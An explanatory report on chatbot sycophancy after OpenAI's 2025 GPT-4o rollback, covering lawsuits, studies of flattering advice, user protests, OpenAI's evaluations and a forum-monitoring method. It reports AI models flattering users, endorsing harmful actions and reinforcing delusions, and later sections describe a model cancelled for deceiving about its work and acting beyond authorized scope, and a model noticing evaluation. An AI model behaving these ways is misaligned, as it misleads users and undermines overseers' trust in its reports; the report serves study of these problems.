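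The courts have so far dealt mostly with procedure. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* explains that OpenAI had sought dismissal because of a separate suit in state court, so the ruling didn't address whether the chatbot was to blame. In San Francisco, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

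The families' lawsuits depend heavily on whether ChatGPT counts as a product or a service. A company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful, but OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would spare it that stricter standard. Courts have usually treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), and it is unclear whether they will make an exception for chatbots. If OpenAI wins this argument, the families can still sue for negligence, but they will have to prove that it failed to take reasonable care. Its executives' response to the March 2025 emails could then become important evidence.

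## Can users be relied on to notice flattery and object to it?

Users forced OpenAI to withdraw HH because its praise was absurd and many of them saw it at once. Most chatbot flattery is milder. In experiments, people tend to prefer a chatbot that takes their side, and many don't notice it doing so. In August 2025, ChatGPT users protested for the opposite reason, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a model that many of them found cold.

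### Advice that takes the user's side

The fullest evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026). The researchers first measured how often 11 language models, including GPT-4o, endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. Their prompts included 3,027 requests for personal advice and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto work before submitting it. Another 2,000 were posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers judge who was in the wrong. In all of these posts, readers had blamed the poster. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time and endorsed the potentially harmful actions 47% of the time.

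The best-known result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This appears to be a gap of 49 percentage points rather than a relative increase. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), the figure covers both the advice requests and the Reddit posts, and a relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts because the human rate there was zero. On this reading, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the advice requests, while people endorsed 39%. Both rates exclude replies that took no explicit position, leaving 885 of the 3,027 requests for the typical model.

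In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) specify that they used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o for these results. They were therefore measuring the ordinary agreeableness of a model that had caused no outcry, not the behavior of HH.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the other, they spent eight rounds discussing a real quarrel of their own with a version of GPT-4o. The percentages below compare people who got approval with people who got disapproval.

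| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, reply in a warm or neutral style | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, reply supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Making amends meant apologizing, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behavior. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel. An apology or admission of fault appeared in 75% of the letters written after a disapproving reply and 50% of those written after an approving reply.

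People nevertheless preferred the approving replies, rating their quality 9–15% higher. In the two experiments for which the researchers give percentages, participants also trusted the approving AI 6–9% more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary flattery. In the live chats, the researchers instructed the critical model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which is harsher than a good adviser would be. They had no neutral condition, partly because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The quarrels in the live chats were also ambiguous, so some participants may well have been in the right, and for them a weaker urge to apologize wasn't necessarily harmful. The imagined quarrels avoid this problem because outside readers had already judged them,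 although four stories is a small sample.

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised a different objection in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a July 2026 letter in *Science*. Meng doubted that highly rated online comments were a fair human baseline, pointing out that people flatter each other too and that a less sycophantic chatbot might also seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

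Cheng and her co-authors replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right baseline depends on the role people expect an AI to play. They had chosen outsiders with no stake in the quarrel because users often treat chatbots as neutral. Judgments from paid online workers gave similar results. They left open whether a comparison with friends or relatives would widen or narrow the gap.

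Meng's point about baselines is a good reason not to rely heavily on the 49% figure. It weakens the experiments much less, because they compared people who had read different replies and didn't depend on how often humans flatter one another.

### Could participants tell?

Stanford's article about the study reports that participants described the flattering and critical AIs as objective at the same rate, and infers that users could not tell when an AI was being too agreeable. The evidence for this is thin. After the live chats, participants wrote freely about their impressions, and Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify comments that described the AI as objective or unbiased. These made up 7% of comments about the flattering model and 8% of comments about the critical one, a difference that chance could easily explain. But more than nine in ten people in each group didn't mention objectivity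 at all, so the result is little evidence of what they thought. Each person had also talked to only one of the models and had nothing to compare it with. The researchers call the analysis limited and exploratory.

In another experiment, researchers asked participants directly how objective the adviser seemed. Flattery made people surer that they were right and less willing to make amends, and these effects were stronger among those who considered the adviser more objective. This fits the idea that flattery works best when people mistake it for a neutral opinion. However, people could also have described the adviser as objective because its reply had already convinced them.

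Noticing flattery may not protect users much. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford that users know that models flatter them but don't know that this makes them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". His experiments offer some indirect support. Participants trusted a reply less when they believed an AI, rather than a person, had written it, but it swayed them just as much. Anat Perry, a psychologist who wasn't involved in the study, said in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that people see more subtly flattering comments the longer they use a chatbot, "and it makes us feel good".

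The result most relevant to April is that a warm, chatty reply had no more effect on people's judgment of the quarrel than a neutral one with the same content. Much of what users mocked in HH was its style, such as the capital letters and "BRO". The models in this study rarely told users outright that they were right. One user had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed, and a model replied that these actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. A developer could therefore remove nearly everything users mocked in HH and still have a model that leaves people less willing to apologize.

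Users' ratings might not expose such a model either. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, created four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by varying its instructions. One was told to put accuracy first, one to be gently supportive, and one to agree with the user even at the cost of the facts, while the fourth had no special instructions. They first asked each version factual questions and had a simulated user push for wrong answers. At the end, the accuracy-first version still had the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the most agreeable one.

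Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the versions. They marked the accuracy-first version down for disagreeing with them. On a five-point scale, they gave it 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most agreeable version, and they were less satisfied with it than with any of the others. The most agreeable version agreed with nearly everything, but its ratings weren't significantly different from the uninstructed model's.

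The study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a small difference that a large A/B test would detect. The policy questions had no right answers, so the study didn't test how people rate a model that misleads them about facts. The accuracy-first version may also have sounded colder, and the researchers can't separate a dislike of its tone from a dislike of disagreement.

### A chatbot that agreed with beginners' mistakes

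*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which bad advice shows up in a score. In the study, 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning tried to repair two programs, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted wine quality. The researchers had planted four errors in each. Students first wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to fix the program with a chatbot's help. Every student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a corrective one for the other, and the researchers varied the order and which chatbot went with which program.

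Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Another model, which students didn't see, had the solutions. It identified any misconception in a student's question and passed it to the chatbot. The corrective chatbot had no further instructions and tended to correct the student. The sycophantic one had instructions to go along with the student's belief. The researchers wanted the two to differ only in whether they agreed with the student, so they didn't add extravagant praise.

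With the corrective chatbot, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement on average. With the sycophantic one, they achieved 5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement, and some made the program worse. The proportion of their questions that were mistaken was similar with both chatbots, and they relied on both about equally often. But they spent 47% of their time acting on unhelpful advice when using the sycophantic chatbot, and 3% when using the corrective one.

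In interviews afterward, 12 of the 24 students said they had noticed no difference between the chatbots. Only seven described anything like agreeableness, and the other five had noticed something else, such as the formatting or the depth of the explanations. Students rated the two chatbots about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment, but they gave the corrective one more credit for suggesting alternatives and believed that their programs had improved more with it.

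The students' explanations are more worrying than the numbers. Many who noticed a difference attributed it to their own questions. One blamed doing badly with the sycophantic chatbot on having asked it irrelevant or uninformed questions, and people who blame themselves have no reason to complain. Another student wrongly insisted that a program wasn't overfitting (learning quirks of its training examples that don't hold for new ones). When the corrective chatbot said that it was, the student ignored the advice and gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability. Training on that rating would have counted against the better answer.

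The study tested students at one university, using a chatbot that the researchers had built to go along with mistakes. Seven out of 24 is 29%, but with a sample this small, the true share who would notice could plausibly be between 15% and 49%. People might also catch on after weeks of use.

A vocal minority can be enough to start a public outcry, as it was in April. But the students who noticed something would have had to stop blaming their own questions before complaining, and a screenshot of bad advice about an unfamiliar program would have persuaded few strangers.

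### What Reddit users noticed

Some users detect sycophancy without a researcher's help. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments made on r/ChatGPT from July to December 2025. They searched for 73 keywords related to sycophancy, because many people describe it without using that word, and then read the material for recurring themes.

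The easiest clue to notice was repeated praise, such as answers that opened with "Perfect" or "Beautiful" whatever the question. Other users ran tests. One who relied on ChatGPT for a startup fed it bad business ideas and found it supported them all. Some pretended to be a different person, or put the same question to Claude or Gemini, to see whether they still got praise. Others reworded a question and found that the answer reversed. These methods are sensible, and several resemble those researchers use. But users have to be suspicious already to try them, and testing a chatbot with a bad idea works only if the user knows the idea is bad.

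Users who noticed sycophancy didn't always object to it. Nearly 8% of the discussion was about custom instructions and similar ways to suppress it. Some people learned to skip the compliments, some moved to other chatbots, and some stopped discussing anything personal with an AI. These responses help the people who adopt them but not the users who haven't noticed the flattery, and a company may never learn why someone left.

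Noshin and colleagues classified about 9.46% of the discussion as negative toward sycophancy and 9.96% as positive. These figures don't show that users were evenly divided. The researchers estimated them by counting words from a list of emotional vocabulary, which can't detect sarcasm. Even a complaint that ChatGPT calls every question "beautiful" contains a positive word. The search terms also selected people who were already discussing the subject, and some four-fifths of the discussion fell into neither group. The figures do support the weaker conclusion that favorable comments about sycophancy weren't rare, even in a forum full of complaints about it.

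Users' comparisons with the past were also unreliable. One remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and not sycophantic, and thought ChatGPT had become too agreeable only after May. Yet users at the time complained of flattery in both April versions, GG and HH. This user may have received unusually sober answers, or been thinking of another month or model. A company that relied on such memories to learn when its model had changed would have looked for the change in the wrong period.

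### Users who say that affirmation helped them

Many of the favorable comments came from people in difficult circumstances. Users wrote on the forum that ChatGPT's validation had helped them recognize abuse, cope with self-criticism, get through a mental health crisis or calm down during an autistic meltdown. Some credited it with saving their lives. One user, who claimed to work in mental wellness, praised GPT-4o for telling people that it took courage to seek support. Another compared its manner to "unconditional positive regard", the psychologist Carl Rogers's term for a therapist's acceptance of a client.

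These accounts deserve to be taken seriously. Nobody can check them, but that is also true of most of the complaints, and the experiments don't contradict the accounts. Cheng and colleagues studied quarrels and deliberately kept the stakes low, so their results don't show what affirmation does for someone leaving an abusive partner. When other people have taught someone to doubt everything they perceive, a chatbot that takes their side may be giving them the more accurate answer.

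The accounts don't establish that agreement was what helped. Telling someone that it took courage to ask for help is warm, but it doesn't endorse a plan or confirm a belief. In the Science experiments, a warm style by itself didn't make people more certain that they were right. That suggests a developer could keep much of what these users valued while making the model more likely to disagree. However, nobody in those experiments was in crisis, and some people may hear even gentle disagreement as rejection.

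Noshin and colleagues conclude that trying to eliminate sycophancy entirely may be misguided, and propose adapting it to the context. They suggest that it could serve a therapeutic purpose for vulnerable people under professional supervision. But ChatGPT normally has no professional supervising it and has only the user's account, so the same reply could help one person leave an abuser and another abandon the people looking after them. Users in the same forum thought that isolated people and people with mental health problems were also the most likely to become dependent on ChatGPT's praise. One described people who cut themselves off from friends trying to help them, because ChatGPT kept confirming that the friends were the problem.

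### The protest to bring GPT-4o back

When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August 2025, it initially removed GPT-4o. For *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) collected 150 posts about the loss from 8 and 9 August, mostly from X, and classified 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones as expressing emotional attachment. One Japanese user wrote that they had cried all morning and asked OpenAI to let people choose the earlier model again. Naito found the posts by searching for GPT-4o by name, which would have favored people who cared about it, so the percentages describe the protesters and not ChatGPT's users in general.

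Attachment to GPT-4o was only part of what drove the #keep4o protest. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the protest. About 27% expressed a relationship with the model and 13% a practical dependence on it, with some overlap, so roughly two-thirds expressed neither. People had spent time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around it, and one called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". Paying customers were especially angry that OpenAI had made the choice for them.

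The reaction to GPT-5 was large enough to show up in general discussion on Reddit. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) compared posts from before and after each major model release. After GPT-5 came out, the share of positive posts fell by 3.5 percentage points and the share of negative ones rose by 10.3, the worst change for any OpenAI release in the study. Complaints rose about the forced upgrade, but also about inconsistent behavior and worse performance in writing and coding. Opinion partly recovered with GPT-5.1, mostly because the anger subsided. The study covers releases with new names, so it has no comparable figure for the April update.

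According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the backlash led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o temporarily for paying users. In early 2026 the company announced that it would end access in February through its API, which outside developers use. The August protest had therefore kept GPT-4o available for about six more months. People continued to object. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorts roughly 57,400 posts from the movement by theme. About 15% concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o, and a similar share concerned OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company.

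### Two protests, opposite demands

Complaints in April led OpenAI to withdraw a model that flattered too much, but complaints in August led it to bring back one that, in tests by Kirgis and colleagues, showed far more sycophancy and other harmful behavior than its replacement. A company that does whatever its angriest users want could therefore make its models either more or less flattering.

Many of the August protesters wanted a tool that worked, some warning before it disappeared, or a choice of models, so it would be unfair to describe them as demanding flattery. It is also unknown how many of them had mocked HH, so the two protests don't show that users changed their minds. Restoring GPT-4o to customers who asked for it was less risky than making it the default for everyone. But the people most attached to the model were probably the most likely to pay for it, and they may have included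 those it was harming.

Strong attachment also makes a faulty model harder to withdraw. Naito argues that once users see a model as a companion, they experience even a safety change as the loss of a friend, which leaves companies and regulators less time to act. He recommends advance notice and a short period in which the old and new models are both available. Rahimzadeh and colleagues likewise advise keeping established models available during a transition where possible. An overlap would answer the complaint about wrecked workflows without committing a company to keep the old model forever. But if the old model is dangerous, an overlap prolongs the danger, so a company that had found a serious fault would have good reason to skip it.

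The April outcry and the August protest each followed an abrupt change that everyone could date. Neither is evidence that users would object to a model that gradually became more agreeable, and the students who blamed their own questions are a reason to think many wouldn't. Complaints are still useful because they help a company decide where to look. In August, OpenAI could have compared how often GPT-4o and GPT-5 sided with users who were in the wrong. This could have helped it work out how much of what people missed was warmth, which it could safely have restored, and how much was agreement.

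## Have the safeguards adopted since then worked?

OpenAI did start testing for sycophancy, and GPT-5 was clearly less sycophantic than GPT-4o. Much less public evidence exists about later models. Some of the company's other promises are hard to check from outside because they concern internal decisions.

### The promises of May 2025

OpenAI made its main commitments in the long post of 2 May. The table lists them alongside what the company has done or published since.

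| Commitment | Evidence since | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch | OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over deception and unauthorized actions | At least once, but no known case for personality |
| Add sycophancy tests to the release process | OpenAI published scores for GPT-5 | Yes for GPT-5, unclear for later models |
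| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | It counted sycophantic replies in GPT-5's A/B tests and later added long simulated conversations | At least in part |
| Give hands-on testing more weight | Outsiders can't see how OpenAI handles testers' objections | Impossible to tell |
| Offer an opt-in "alpha" test in some cases | The model release notes mention none up to 18 August 2026 | No sign of it |
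| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | Small changes of tone now get an entry, usually without limitations | About half |

The promise about hands-on testing is important because some of those testers had noticed something wrong with HH before its launch. To check whether OpenAI is keeping it, an outsider would need to know how often testers object to a model and how often OpenAI launches it anyway. The promise about alpha testing is weaker. OpenAI said only that it planned an alpha test "in some cases", so it could run none for years without technically breaking the promise.

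OpenAI's announcements of model changes have improved. In August 2024, OpenAI jokingly described a new GPT-4o in its *Model Release Notes* as "Bug fixes and performance improvements" and admitted that it was still working out how to measure and explain changes in behavior. By 2026, even a small change of tone got its own entry, though often only a sentence or two. In June 2025, OpenAI also announced in the notes that it was withdrawing a version of another model, o4-mini, after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags.

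OpenAI has been less forthcoming about limitations. It warned in June 2025 that a new voice mode might produce sounds resembling ads or background music, but its entries for five updates to ChatGPT's fast "Instant" models between January and May 2026 list no known weaknesses in how the models behave. The notes can also be late. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the thinking time for two of GPT-5.2 Thinking's settings and accidentally shortened it for a third. None of these changes appears in the notes until 4 February, although the company may have announced the deliberate ones elsewhere.

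OpenAI's tests now also cover emotional reliance. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in September, includes tests in which simulated users hold long conversations about mental health, self-harm or emotional reliance. A grader checks every reply, so a model that gives bad advice halfway through can't pass by ending well. GPT-6 Astra did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on all three subjects.

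OpenAI also collected ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, then checked whether GPT-6 Astra repeated it. This is a safer use of feedback than in April 2025, when a thumbs-up could directly reward a flattering answer. The user's complaint only supplies a test question, and a separate grader decides whether the new answer is right. The method is limited to mistakes that someone noticed, so it is better suited to catching wrong dates than undeserved praise that users welcome.

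### How OpenAI measured GPT-5

OpenAI trained GPT-5 directly against sycophancy. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored the model's responses for sycophancy in conversations resembling those on ChatGPT, then used the scores as a reward signal. This could offset other signals that favored flattery, and OpenAI expected it to be more effective than rewriting the system prompt.

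The company then measured the result in two ways. The first was an offline evaluation, using messages that resembled real traffic and could lead a model to give a bad answer. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 that took over its role scored 0.052, and the slower reasoning version scored 0.040, where lower is better.

For the second measurement, OpenAI took a random sample of replies from real conversations in early A/B tests. It found that sycophancy was 69% less common with fast GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had not counted sycophantic replies in HH's A/B test.

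The 69% and 75% are relative reductions, and OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate. A 69% reduction would leave 3.1% of replies sycophantic if GPT-4o's rate was 10%, but 0.31% if it was 1%. The company called these figures preliminary and gave no sample size. It identified the older model only as "the most recent GPT-4o", which was almost certainly not HH, so we can't infer from the scores how badly HH would have done.

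A bigger uncertainty is whether the grader that supplied the training reward also scored the tests, which OpenAI doesn't say. If it did, GPT-5 may partly have learned to be sycophantic in ways that the grader misses. The A/B result makes it less likely that GPT-5 had merely learned to handle the test questions, but the same grading errors would affect the scores on real traffic.

OpenAI has continued to train on what users like. GPT-5 came with a router that chooses which model answers, and OpenAI trains it partly on how often people prefer the responses. This is less direct than rewarding flattery inside the model, but the router could still learn to favor whichever model people find more agreeable, unless the other signals it learns from, such as measured correctness, prevent that.

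In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reported that the update cut responses that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. By those figures, which cover much more than sycophancy, the August version had fallen short roughly three to five times as often. It had scored well against GPT-4o but still had much room to improve in the conversations where agreement can do the most damage.

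### What outside testers found

Kirgis and colleagues provide a better check than another score from OpenAI, because they used human graders and tested ChatGPT in the interface that ordinary people use. They took 14 opening messages from Spiral-Bench, a public benchmark, on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies, delusions of grandeur and pseudoscience. They ran each one with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in ChatGPT and through the API, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Two research assistants looked for eight behaviors in the replies, such as pushback and harmful advice, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

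In ChatGPT, GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o, as OpenAI had claimed. It also responded better as a conversation developed. Both models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the beginning, while GPT-5 did so more as the simulated user's situation got worse.

GPT-5 still averaged nearly one point of sycophancy per turn, and it flattered the user more than it pushed back. Kirgis and colleagues describe this as one sycophantic behavior on almost every turn, which may overstate how constant it was. They count a strong instance as three points, so one very flattering reply in every three would produce the same average. The two graders also agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 for individual behaviors. The comparison between the models is more reliable than the exact scores because it came out the same with either grader.

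Their most useful finding may be that a model can behave quite differently through the API than in ChatGPT. Researchers usually test through the API because they can automate it, but GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behavior there as in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better there. With GPT-5, bad behavior therefore fell to about a third of the GPT-4o level in ChatGPT, but to a sixth or less through the API. Someone who tested only the API would have thought the improvement far bigger than it was in ChatGPT.

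The researchers also compared their API results from early October with Spiral-Bench's from mid-August. In August, GPT-5 had shown about ten times as much bad behavior as good. By October the good outweighed the bad by a similar margin, while GPT-4o had hardly changed. Kirgis and colleagues present this as a warning that a model can change completely under the same name. The warning is fair, but OpenAI may have disclosed this change. In its release notes, it announced a 3 October update to GPT-5 Instant that was meant to calm conversations with people in distress. That update could explain the reversal if the researchers ran their tests after it.

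Other outside groups found an improvement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, worked with a team of Stanford psychiatrists to compare the two models in October 2025. GPT-5 was better at recognizing mental health problems and gave advice suited to each condition. But Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, said it couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards in long conversations more reliable. The MIT lab that had studied heavy users found that GPT-5 did much better in simulated crises but was still weak when people described feeling addicted to a chatbot.

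OpenAI retired both GPT-4o and GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, so these results don't show how its current models behave. In a newer experiment, Naveed and Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini, which OpenAI offered to free users from March 2026. The model was much better at keeping to the right answer under pressure when instructed to put accuracy first. We can't generalize from a small model to OpenAI's best ones, but the result suggests that some of the small model's sycophancy was avoidable without retraining.

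### Anthropic's figures for Claude

Sycophancy can also vary a lot by subject, which OpenAI's overall scores for GPT-5 don't show. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers 37,657 conversations in which people sought guidance, sorted into nine subjects. An automatic classifier checked for sycophancy based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. Anthropic reports sycophantic behavior in 9% of conversations, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships.

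The figure for relationships is the more troubling of the two because relationships were one of the four most common subjects, which together made up over 75% of the conversations. Claude usually gets only the user's side of a quarrel, with nobody else there to correct it. In experiments on this kind of advice, Cheng and colleagues found that approving replies made people less willing to apologize.

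Claude's 9% and GPT-5's 5.2% don't show which model is more sycophantic, because the two companies measured different things. OpenAI used messages chosen because they could provoke a bad answer, while Anthropic looked at real requests for guidance. Anthropic also counted whole conversations, in which a chatbot has several chances to give a sycophantic reply. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of being sycophantic, 9.6% of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one. Each company also graded its own model by its own definition. Until somebody tests both models on the same conversations, Anthropic's result is mainly useful for showing how sycophancy varies by subject. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations overall, but in a quarter of those about relationships.

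### Pressure to make ChatGPT warmer

GPT-5's more restrained manner soon became a commercial worry. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo's goals included raising daily active users by 5% by year's end.

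OpenAI could have pursued a target for daily users without flattering them, by making answers faster or more accurate. But HH had also done well on how often people came back. Staff who have to raise that number by a fixed date have a reason to welcome anything that raises it, including a personality their colleagues distrust.

OpenAI was tightening its rules at about the same time. On 27 October it extended the Model Spec's self-harm section to cover delusions and mania, and told its models not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance. Earlier that month, though, Altman had written that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and he now wanted to give users back a friendlier chatbot. On 12 November, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1* (2025) introduced a "warmer" version of its most-used model and said users had made clear that AI should be "enjoyable to talk to". Axios'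 *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) reported that the update also added personality settings such as "Friendly", "Candid" and "Quirky".

Optional settings are a reasonable answer to people who want different things, and they fit OpenAI's argument after the rollback that one personality couldn't suit everyone. But most people probably keep the default, and OpenAI went on adjusting it:

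| Date in 2026 | Model | Change OpenAI described |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, better at adapting its tone |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer dead ends, caveats and overly declarative phrases |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural in everyday conversation |

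Some of this back-and-forth followed contradictory complaints. TechRound, a British business site, complained in 2026 that ChatGPT praised questions instead of challenging them. It took the 16 March update as an admission of this. That reads too much into a note about teasers, but teasers are a related fault because they keep a conversation going, as HH had also tried to do. Other users evidently found ChatGPT too ready to object. OpenAI said the 3 March update, which reduced caveats, directly reflected user feedback. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra was less likely to add "unnecessarily judgmental caveats".

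Both groups could have been right about the same model. A chatbot can call a question brilliant, add an unnecessary lecture and fail to mention the real flaw in the user's plan. Removing the praise and the lecture would please almost everyone without improving the advice. The return of a warmer tone is therefore not evidence that sycophancy returned, especially since Cheng and colleagues found that warmth alone didn't make people more certain they were right.

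OpenAI could settle the matter by running the sycophancy test it used for GPT-5 on every later default model and publishing the scores. It seems to have given sycophancy less prominence. The safety chapter of its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has headings for disallowed content, images and mental health, but none for sycophancy. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra doesn't include sycophancy among its seven main points. OpenAI may well still run the test and report the results under another heading or keep them private. In August 2026 it clarified in the Model Spec how models should handle users' false or unsupported premises, so it hadn't lost interest in the problem.

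### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

The best evidence that OpenAI will now block a launch over a model's behavior is from September 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, particularly on tasks done without human help. Moon (2026) writes in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* that the New York Times gave a similar account.

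Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope users had authorized and one of whether it reported its actions truthfully (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). The Journal wrote that the model pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe (quoted in Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*). It had improved on "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. Jain called this a trade-off, since a model trained to persist may also persist when it should stop and ask.

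This looks a lot like the rule OpenAI announced in May 2025, which listed deception among the concerns that could block a launch. Before the April update, OpenAI had used its deception tests mostly to track progress. This time, a worse result helped stop a model that was better in other ways, so users didn't have to discover the fault.

But the May 2025 promise may not have been the reason for the cancellation. Earlier in 2026, during difficult cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models had taken seriously misaligned actions in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Afterward OpenAI tightened its controls and introduced alignment tests that Astra-class models had to pass before staff could use them widely. Those newer rules could have led to the same decision. OpenAI also had relatively little to lose by cancelling, because it had released GPT-6 Astra only on 3 September and could keep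 selling it.

It is also unclear how strict OpenAI's standard was. In coding tests designed to provoke dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, had misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.1 could therefore have been less honest than its immediate predecessor but more honest than Sol. If so, OpenAI was applying a fairly strict rule against new models being worse than their predecessors. The reports don't give the scores, so this is only a possibility.

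Failing such a test is stronger evidence than passing one, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual. Apollo Research, an outside group that examined GPT-6 Astra, found that the model mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were weak evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

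HH would still have been harder to block than GPT-6.1. OpenAI had two worse test results to justify cancelling GPT-6.1, while the case against HH rested on testers' impressions. Blocking HH would also have required OpenAI to overrule its customers to protect them. Cancelling GPT-6.1 didn't, because users have their own reasons to dislike a model that lies about finished work or acts without permission.

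## Could a slow failure be detected without a public outcry?

The outcry of April 2025 followed a sudden change, but delusions and dependence built up over weeks in private conversations. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, tested whether monitoring posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum could have revealed such problems sooner. They found that a fairly simple monitor would have detected a rise in emotional reliance on ChatGPT in October 2024, six months before the rollback. The statistics are sound, but the monitor measured what people posted about, which is not a direct measure of sycophancy or harm.

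### How the monitor works

The researchers collected 137,154 posts by 89,346 users from December 2022 to November 2025, leaving out very short posts and those with fewer than two comments. Software turned each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learned recurring topics, or features, without a preset list, and described each post with a handful of them. A language model gave each feature a readable name, such as "login problems".

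The monitor, PuLSE, works through the posts day by day and runs two tests. One checks whether the current features still describe new posts well. If the error grows by more than 5%, the researchers retrain the network on everything posted so far, which happened only three times in three years. The other tests whether the share of posts containing a chosen feature has risen by more than 5% from its past level, with the null hypothesis that it has not.

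An ordinary statistical test is unsuitable here, because someone who repeats it every day will sooner or later get a false alarm. PuLSE instead keeps a running score that starts at 1. If m is the limit (1.05 times the past frequency) and x is today's frequency, then:

> new score = old score × (1 + λ × (x − m))

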